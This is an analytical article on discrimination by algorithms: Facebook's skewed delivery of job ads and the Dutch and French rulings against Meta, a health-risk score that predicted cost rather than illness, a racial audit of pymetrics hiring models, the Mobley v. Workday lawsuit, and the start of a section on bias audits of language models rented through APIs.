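The campaign group Global Witness ran similar tests outside the United States. It took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid Facebook to advertise them with neutral pictures and wording. In France, about nine in ten people who saw an ad for a mechanic were men. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*) that tests in the Netherlands had similar results. Facebook showed ads for electricians mainly to men and ads for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women.

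Unlike the paired ads, these tests did not control for qualifications. More men than women may be trained mechanics, so the French result alone does not show how much of the skew was unjustified. But European equality law does not require the person complaining to explain how an algorithm works. Evidence of a difference can be enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which the company then has to rebut.

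Campaigners took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex. Indirect discrimination is roughly the European counterpart of disparate impact. The institute treated the display of job ads as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, according to the complainants' lawyers in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Meta Ireland, which provides that service, therefore had a duty not to discriminate, whatever the employer intended. The institute accepted that Global Witness's research had established a presumption of discrimination. It also found that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights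 body rules*.

Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor said the company acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm used sex, age, interests and location to decide who saw which ads. The complainants also presented evidence of differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. It found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation quoted in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and called this indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France deliver job ads without discriminating, and gave them three months to report what they had done. Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters,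 *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). A spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

The two bodies are not courts, and their rulings are not binding on Meta, though complainants can cite the findings if they sue. Bannor called the Dutch decision the first in Europe to hold a big technology company to account under national equal treatment law.

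The French deadline passed in early 2026, and there appears to be no public record of how Meta responded. An October 2026 report by Anadolu Ajansı describes both rulings but mentions no change to how Facebook delivers job ads. It says Meta had extended its limits on targeting by age, sex and postcode to Canada and the EU. Those limits do not address the main finding, because the skew in Global Witness's tests arose after the advertiser had chosen its audience.

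### The defence that people see what they are likely to want

Platforms justify their use of predictions by saying that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to click. Users may benefit too, since most people prefer ads that interest them. Ali and colleagues found that an ad for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, while an ad for hip-hop albums reached one that was 13% white. They accept that the system could be working as intended in this case.

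A job ad is different because people who miss it can lose the chance of a job they would have wanted. At the predicted click rates, 30 of the 1,000 men and 20 of the 1,000 women in the garage example would click on the ad if they saw it. It reached 900 men and 100 women, so about 27 of the 30 interested men (90%) saw it, but only about 2 of the 20 interested women (10%). The difference in average interest does not justify treating two equally interested people so differently.

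The garage also gained little from the skew. Its ad got 29 clicks from 1,000 views, while an audience split evenly between men and women would have produced 25.

The example assumes that Facebook's predictions depend only on sex. If the model could identify the 50 people who would click, it could show the ad to all of them. The audience would then be 60% male, but no interested woman would miss the ad. The defence is therefore stronger when predictions reflect individual interests and weaker when they rely on group averages. Facebook's predictions probably fall in between, since Meta uses interests as well as sex. Outsiders would need Meta's predictions for individual users to measure how much each contributes.

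The paired ads rule out differences in skill as an explanation for who saw each ad, but women may prefer Instacart to Domino's, and Facebook may have predicted that correctly. US employment law makes an exception for genuine qualifications, but not for a group's average preferences. Imana and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether that law applies to ad platforms.

In some cases the skew doesn't match people's interests. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research in which an ad for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, although women who saw it were more likely to click. This was probably because other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach women, which made it cost more to show them the ad.

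Predictions can also reinforce themselves, both in hiring and in ad delivery. If Facebook rarely shows women ads for mechanics' jobs, it learns little about which women would respond to them. It could find out by showing some job ads without using predicted response, though it would lose a few clicks.

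## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the score they bought predicted how much each patient would cost. Facebook's software, by contrast, predicted who would click, as its advertisers had asked.

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give people with complex health problems help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software that calculates health-risk scores to decide whom to consider. The software in this case was Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of the insurance and health services company UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such scores to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

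Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, published in *Science*.

### An audit from a hospital's own records

The data came from a large academic hospital. The researchers found the bias through routine statistical checks while studying the effects of care management programmes, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, followed between 2013 and 2015.

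For each patient, the researchers had the insurance claims the model used, the score it produced, and the following year's costs, diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. They also knew the model's target variable. Unlike the black-box testers of Google's and Facebook's systems, they could compare each score with what later happened to the patient.

The team finished its analysis before having any contact with the manufacturer, and no confidentiality agreement restricted what the team could publish. Other hospitals that buy such a score could run a similar test, because they hold both the scores and the health records. The main limitation is that the detailed data came from a single hospital.

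The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them.

### How an accurate prediction produced a biased choice

The model used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital treated a high prediction as a sign of great medical need. But as *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) points out, patients with similar needs will have different costs if some find it harder to get care.

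At this hospital, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest other causes, such as poor transport, the demands of jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

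Suppose that Anna and Beth each have four chronic illnesses. Anna sees her specialists regularly and cost $12,000 last year. Beth can rarely get time off work for appointments and cost $8,000. An invented model uses the formula

predicted cost = $1,000 × number of chronic illnesses + 0.5 × last year's cost.

It predicts $4,000 + $6,000 = $10,000 for Anna and $4,000 + $4,000 = $8,000 for Beth, and both predictions may turn out to be exactly right. If the hospital selects everyone above $9,500, Anna gets extra help and Beth doesn't. With the same past spending, Beth would need six illnesses to qualify.

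The real score had the same problem. The table compares Black and white patients with similar scores.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia.

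### Why the usual checks would have missed it

A common test of a score is whether it means the same thing for each group. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the test is whether

average of Y for Black patients with score R = average of Y for white patients with score R.

The two sides differ by only 3% at the median score and 4% in the top group when Y is cost, but they are far apart when Y is the number of illnesses. A vendor that checks accuracy by group will normally use the outcome it trained the model on. Here that was cost, so the model would have passed. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that such evaluations can approve a model that predicts the proxy accurately but is invalid for its real purpose.

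Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. The resulting impact ratio of 0.63 would have made white patients look like the disadvantaged group. But Black patients were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients, so the score should have selected even more of them.

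Deleting race from the inputs could not have helped, because the developer had already left it out. Beth's score is low because her past spending was low and the model predicts future spending. Adding race to a model that predicts cost might make the bias worse, since the model could then predict lower costs for Black patients than for equally ill white patients.

A model built by two IBM researchers is consistent with this. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey* (Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy, 2019) used national survey data to predict which people would be in the most expensive 10%. The model's inputs included race but not past spending. It selected 10.7% of white people but only 6.8% of Black people, and the Black people it selected later spent almost twice as many nights in hospital as the white people it selected. When the researchers gave some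 training examples more weight to offset the racial imbalance, the model selected 9.9% of white people and 11% of Black people, and its accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Coston proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than a forbidden one, such as race. Impact Pro would probably have passed if race were the forbidden outcome, because Black and white patients had similar average scores (the 52nd and 50th percentiles). A hospital could instead treat high spending as the forbidden outcome and measures of illness as the acceptable ones, but it would first have to suspect that cost was the problem.

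### Changing the target variable

To estimate how many places Black patients were losing, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation. They swapped a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated this until the next patients in line were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but no retrained model produced it. The rise came from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model would have to predict from earlier records.

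In a separate test of the effect of retraining, the researchers built three models, each with a different target variable and none using race as an input. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black share of the group |
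|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the score to predict chronic illnesses instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. These patients accounted for less of the hospital's total spending than those selected by total cost, but for almost as much of its avoidable spending. Care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, so a hospital would lose little by making this change. Predicting only the costs that the programme could prevent was also much less biased than predicting total costs.

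The researchers also found that doctors corrected only a small part of the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses would have produced 26.9%.

### The manufacturer's response

When the researchers contacted Optum, the company repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company, without pay, on a new target that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

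Optum nevertheless told Nature that the study's conclusion was "misleading", because the cost model was only one of many factors meant to guide the choice of patients, and the doctor's expertise was the most important. The enrolment figures weaken this defence, at least for the hospital in the study. UnitedHealth also said the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). The model did predict cost well, but hospitals were using its score to find people who needed care.

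On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. There appears to be no public record of how that inquiry ended, or of an independent test of a corrected version.

Optum's choice of target was normal for the industry. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models, including Optum's, by how well they predicted cost.

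Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should compare an algorithm with human decisions before concluding that it makes things worse. In unpublished comparisons in other fields, his team found that algorithms were biased, but less so than people. The hospital's data cannot show whether this is also true of Impact Pro, because its doctors had the score to help them choose patients, and nobody knows whom they would have chosen without it.

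### Later tests and criticism

Later work suggests that predicting cost does not always produce this bias. The actuarial firm Milliman sells competing scores that also predict cost. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, compared 135,247 Black Medicare patients with the same number of white patients of similar ages. Among those in the top 3% of scores from one model, white patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients averaged 21.5.

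Rode and Leida think one reason is that Milliman's models do not use past costs. If the invented model ignored last year's costs, Anna and Beth would get the same score. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) supports this explanation. Using data released with the Obermeyer study, it found that a model trained to predict cost could identify patients with several chronic diseases more accurately and equitably without some of its inputs.

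But Milliman was testing its own product, and the test counted only illnesses that appeared in insurance claims. If no doctor had diagnosed one of Beth's illnesses, both her score and the illness count used to check it would be too low. Retraining a model to predict recorded illnesses has the same weakness.

Enrolment can also distort the cost data. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) found that the error in using cost to measure illness differed between enrolled and unenrolled patients, probably because closer supervision leads to more care and so higher bills. A cost model retrained on such data could favour patients who are already enrolled.

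Even a perfect measure of illness might not identify the patients who would benefit most from the programme. Some very sick people may gain little from extra appointments, while others with fewer illnesses might avoid a crisis with them. A hospital would have to compare similar patients with and without the extra help to find out who benefits.

### Rules for clinical scores in 2025 and 2026

A 2024 federal regulation bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. In *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, the American College of Radiology said these programmes had until 1 May 2025 to comply, and warned that the government's enforcement plans had become unclear. In June 2026, after a court struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity, the Department of Health and Human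 Services (HHS) said it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age and disability.

Under the regulation, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that "measure race, color, national origin, sex, age, or disability", and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them (Code of Federal Regulations). This duty would cover Impact Pro because it used age and sex, although those inputs did not cause the bias that researchers found. The duty would not cover a model that used only diagnoses and past spending, even though it could have the same bias, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply. HHS has not specified how often hospitals must check a tool, according to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*.

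Hospitals are about to lose a source of information for such checks. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified health-record software have had to give users 31 kinds of information about any predictive tool in the software, including its intended use, training data and validation, and to manage the tool's risks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a rule finalised on 26 October 2026 removes both requirements. According to the law firm Reed Smith, when the government proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

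The final rule removes 14 of the 60 certification requirements, rather than the 34 first proposed, but it still drops the disclosures about AI. Most of it takes effect on 27 December 2026. Hospitals can still ask vendors what a score predicts and how they tested it, but certification will no longer require vendors to answer.

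## A hiring vendor's recommendations on four million applications

Researchers found the bias in the health-risk score using only one hospital's records. They would learn less about a hiring model from one employer's records, because the employer sees only its own applicants, while the vendor may be screening many of the same people for other companies. Vendors have records from all their customers but rarely let outsiders study them.

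Pymetrics, a vendor now owned by Harver, made an exception. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the employers had annual revenues above $5 billion. The researchers' contract let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper before publication, but not change or block the findings.

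### How the games become a recommendation

Pymetrics assesses applicants using 12 or 16 short online games rather than résumés. The games are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and willingness to take risks, and the software turns how each applicant plays into a long list of numbers.

To build a model for a client, pymetrics trained a classifier on two sets of players. The positive examples were at least 50 people who already worked in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' database. The classifier gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The employer sees "recommend" if the score is above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it is below. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the threshold. A hiring manager was unlikely to look at these, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average.

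The model therefore predicts resemblance to existing staff, a proxy for being good at the job. The random players had not failed at the work, so the model learns whatever sets the staff apart from other people, whether or not it helps them do the job. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026) that the employers' workforces probably weren't very diverse, although the data did not include their makeup.

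Bana guesses that the way people play acts as a proxy for race. One game measures willingness to take risks by having players pop balloons, and she noted that risk looks different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. She stressed that the study has no evidence about causes.

Pymetrics knew of the danger and tried to remove bias from every model it built. In an earlier study funded by the company, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. Bommasani and colleagues do not establish why gaps appeared anyway. One possible reason is that later applicants differed from the players on whom pymetrics had checked the model, since a model that stays within a limit on one set of people can exceed it on another.

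### Testing each position separately

The researchers counted a position as failing for a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8, which breaks the four-fifths rule, and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant. They tested significance with a Z statistic and a cutoff of 1.96, as in the study that compared pairs of Facebook job ads.

Anyone who runs hundreds of such tests will get some failures by luck. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which starts from each test's p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank i, for which

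pᵢ ≤ (i/m) × 0.05.

Only the tests up to that rank count as significant. On average, this keeps false alarms to no more than about 5% of the significant results. This correction reduced the number of positions that failed for Black applicants from 136 to 82, of which about four could be false alarms.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions that failed | Share of the group's applications that went to failing positions |
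|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The impact ratio for Black applicants across all positions is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Pymetrics' own researchers had published similar pooled figures and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. When each position was tested separately, more than a tenth failed for Black applicants. These positions received a disproportionately large share of Black applicants' applications, partly because a gap is easier to confirm when many people apply.

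If the failing positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have gone forward. The Asian figure is larger because pymetrics received about five times as many applications from Asian people.

In the paper, 26% of Black applicants' applications went to failing positions, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to one. The university's summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26% as the share of applicants. It also says that the tools "increase racial bias", which the study cannot show, because nobody knows whom these employers would have chosen without pymetrics.

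Sex alone made little difference. Only 1.75% of the positions tested failed for women, and a single position failed for men. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions that failed for Black women, and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions that failed for Black men. Both figures are well above the 25.9% for all Black applicants. Part of the increase may come from the method, because dividing applicants by both race and sex creates more and smaller groups. The highest selection rate among many small groups is often high by luck, which makes the other groups look worse.

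### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job, with these invented results.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 180 of 200 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.89 |
| Finance | 20 of 100 (20%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.40 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 300 (67%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.90 |

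In the pooled figures Black applicants do slightly better than white ones, and the ratio passes. In the finance job they are only 0.4 times as likely to get a recommendation. That gap is no accident, since

Z = (0.50 − 0.20) / √[0.40 × 0.60 × (1/100 + 1/200)] = 0.30 / 0.06 = 5.

Stanford HAI explains a similar example by saying that the two patterns cancel each other out, but pooling can hide a gap even without cancellation. If the warehouse had recommended 160 of its 200 Black applicants, or 80%, its rate would have been the same for both groups. The pooled rate would then be 60% for each group, a ratio of 1.0, while the finance ratio would still be 0.4. The gap disappears because most of the Black applicants in the example applied to the warehouse, where the recommendation rate was higher. An auditor therefore can't make pooling safe by checking that no job favours Black applicants.

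Grouping jobs by occupation also hides gaps. Across computing and mathematical jobs, the impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which just passes the 0.8 threshold, but 8 of the 48 positions failed. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation group with a combined ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Its ratio was 0.65, based on only eight positions.

The argument for testing each job separately is that a rejected finance applicant gains nothing when the same vendor recommends someone else for a warehouse job. The US guidelines also called for measuring adverse impact job by job, before the EEOC voted to rescind them. But pooling results across jobs remains common, and according to Bommasani and colleagues, the official guidance for New York City's bias audit law appears to call for it.

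### Rejection by every employer

Many employers rely on the same few vendors. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one company, HireVue. Kathleen Creel, another of the researchers, warned that a dominant vendor's "quirks or shortfalls can be present across that entire sector" (Lichtenberg, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, 2026).

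To find out whether pymetrics' models tended to reject the same people, the researchers compared their results with what independent decisions would produce. If position j recommends a share sⱼ of its applicants, the chance that k independent positions all reject someone is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ).

In the data, 10% of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, those figures would be about 3% and about one in 6,000. The study's own baseline differs somewhat because it used each position's actual rejection rate. The observed rate was above that baseline for every number of applications.

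The figure for ten applications has drawn the most attention, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it describes about 3,600 of 35,712 people. Most applicants (84%) applied to only one pymetrics position.

Some agreement between pymetrics' models is inevitable because twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics stores the results and reuses them for up to 330 days. Someone who plays badly because they are tired will have those results used in every application during that time. Different models give different weights to the same game results, so an applicant to two companies that use pymetrics gets the same score twice only if both use the same model. Lichtenberg makes this claim without that condition. Of pymetrics' 555 models, 42 served more than one employer, and few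 people applied to two employers that shared a model.

A comparison with an earlier experiment is less convincing. Other researchers had sent about 83,000 applications with made-up résumés to 108 large US companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and personal traits as one applicant, and found about as many universal rejections as independent decisions would produce. Of the invented applicants to four positions, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with a predicted 33.3%. They suggest that the extra agreement in the pymetrics data may be particular to screening by a single vendor.

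But the experiment's designers had made their résumés equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters working independently would tend to reject the same people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality and that this weakens the finding. People who find work also tend to stop applying, so frequent applicants may include an unusually high number of people whom employers keep rejecting.

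A simulation avoids the second problem, the effect of applicants' persistence. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran the game results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models and got usable results for 939 of them. Each person was recommended by at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated applications by drawing models at random for each person from those that had at least one applicant in common with the models the person had really faced. This pool averaged 145 models. A person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The models therefore agree more than independent decisions would, although some of that agreement could reflect real differences in ability.

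### The philosophical case against the worry

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that even if every employer used the same algorithm, no more people would be left without work. Suppose two employers have one job each and use the same algorithm, which ranks three candidates in the order Ana, Ben, Cara. The first employer hires Ana, so the second hires Ben, although the first turned him down. Cara gets no job, but one of the three would also miss out if the employers used different rankings. The number of jobs determines how many people miss out, and the algorithms affect only who they are.

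Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a screening matters much unless it leads to a job. Creel has argued that applicants had a chance only if a person considered their application. They reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start of the season.

This is a good answer to the claim that shared vendors cause unemployment, and the pymetrics study couldn't support that claim anyway, because it has no data on hires. But it also matters who misses out. If the same people keep missing out, they may be out of work for longer, which research has linked to worse finances and health. Hedden and Raghavan reply to this objection that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent performance, so its rankings would change from year to year. Pymetrics' models respond to neither, because they use only the games, which an applicant can't replay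 for 330 days.

The same fact weakens Hedden and Raghavan's reply to the worry that, if employers passed scores directly to one another, a rejected applicant could not improve before the next application. They object that this worry assumes a caricature, an algorithm that uses only traits people can't change, but pymetrics is close to that for most of a year.

They argue that whether a shared algorithm is worse for a group than separate ones depends on how the algorithms are biased. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared ranking shuts out a whole group only if it puts all its members in the bottom ten. If the 90 employers use separate algorithms, a candidate whom all of them rank second can still end up with nothing, because each employer may prefer someone else. Sharing one algorithm would therefore be worse if every available algorithm put some group at the bottom, but separate algorithms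 could be worse if none did. Pymetrics' results fall between these extremes. No model shut out a whole race, but the failures were concentrated, with 82 positions failing for Black applicants and four for white ones.

Hedden and Raghavan take one objection to shared algorithms more seriously. Several algorithms that make different mistakes can together choose better candidates than a single one. In an earlier model by Raghavan and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, two employers can each have good reason to pick a shared algorithm because it is more accurate, even though they would hire better people overall if each used its own. Averaging the scores of many algorithms into one might solve this, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure it is practical.

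They also see an advantage in sharing, because discrimination may be easier to find and correct when a single algorithm produces the outcomes. In the pymetrics study, for example, researchers could hardly have collected comparable records from 156 employers if each had built its own system. None of these arguments affects the adverse impact results, which would be a concern at each employer even if no other company used pymetrics.

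### Missing data on race and hiring

About 60% of applicants have no race recorded, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask. The researchers therefore believe they undercounted the affected applicants and positions, especially because they could not test positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction, because people who state their race may apply for different jobs or play the games differently than people who don't.

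The applicants also came from around the world. Only 16% listed the United States as their country, and more than half listed no country, so US law may not apply to some of the failing positions. Where it does apply, adverse impact can lead to an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell how well the scores predicted job performance, or whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with smaller gaps.

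Also, a recommendation only puts an applicant among those a recruiter considers, and some clients saw three or five categories instead of two. Treating "do not recommend" as a rejection is reasonable when thousands of people apply for a position, but the study did not observe what recruiters did. They could have narrowed or widened the racial gap among the people they considered. The results may not hold for other kinds of screening, such as language models that read résumés.

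Bana's advice to employers would fill some of these gaps. She suggests letting a random group of applicants through the first stage regardless of their scores and seeing how they do. An employer could then estimate how many good candidates its model turns away.

Vendors may be less willing to share data after a result like this one. Harver did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment. Bommasani and colleagues want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data, as European law does for very large online platforms.

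### Mobley v. Workday

A pending US lawsuit concerns whether a vendor can be liable when its software helps employers reject people. The defendant is Workday, whose software is separate from pymetrics' and does not appear in the study. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. He says he applied to more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected each time, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicant Seeks to Expand AI Workplace Screener Lawsuit* (2025). Workday says the claims are false, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

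In January 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint because it did not show that Workday was an "employment agency", a type of organisation that discrimination law covers. He filed a new version, arguing that Workday could also be an indirect employer or the employers' agent. The EEOC supported all three theories in a brief, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

In July 2024, Lin accepted only the agent theory. She found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. At that point in a lawsuit, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the ruling did not find that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

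The theory matters because each employer sees only its own decision about Mobley. If only employers could be liable, he would have to sue them one at a time, and a pattern across 100 companies would be hard to prove in any single case.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. She accepted that Mobley had alleged a unified policy of using Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined. *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

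The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims based on race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse, and also to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. Each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday argues that a court could therefore decide only job by job whether it had acted as an employer's agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

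Some of Workday's other points are weaker. It notes that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not. But most applications anywhere end that way, so a useful comparison would need the rates for older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. The data Workday handed over don't include age, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse it and nobody has yet been able to make that comparison.

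The pymetrics study could help either side in a case like this. It shows that a vendor's pooled figures can look fair even when some positions fail badly, so a good overall average would not clear Workday. But most positions in the study passed, which fits Workday's argument that a court must examine each job separately. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she sides with Workday on both, the company could still be liable as an agent, but applicants might have to prove their claims individually.

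## Language models rented through an API, audited three times

Pymetrics built its own hiring models, so it decided when they changed. Many companies now build screening, support and advice tools on a general language model that another firm trains, hosts and eventually replaces. Test results for such a tool apply only until that firm changes the model.

### Where bias can enter

A software company that sells a résumé screener might rent access to a language model run by a provider such as OpenAI or Google. The company sends each résumé to the model with written instructions, called a prompt, which might tell the model to act as a recruiter and answer yes or no. The screener then turns the answers into something an employer can use, such as a ranked list.

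Bias can enter at the provider through the training text or through post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In hiring tests, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that post-training slightly shifted how models treated age and made different models' biases more alike, so switching providers may not help. Providers also choose safety filters and default settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards. These mostly concern biology and cybersecurity, but a filter on other subjects could affect some applicants more than others.

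The customer's prompt or the design of the product can create a gap that was absent when the provider tested the model. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, changing the applicants' names. The facts stayed largely the same, but the tone varied subtly with the name, mainly in the most extreme summaries. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions and did not consistently harm one group. An audit that compares average selection rates could miss this instability.

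### The investment experiment

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models to act as venture capitalists. Each request described a start-up with an AI language-learning tool, and the model replied whether it would invest and how much, in euros. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed between requests, making this a substitution test. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latin American, Kurdish or Roma. Half of the founders had studied at Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and half at the less famous University of Utah, University of Sussex or Harbin Institute of Technology.

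These details combined to make 216 different founders. Facchini ran each one 25 times, so testing one model on one start-up took 5,400 calls. The first round, in September 2025, covered models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Mistral. The second, a year later, added Anthropic. The third, in October 2026, used six start-ups instead of one, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

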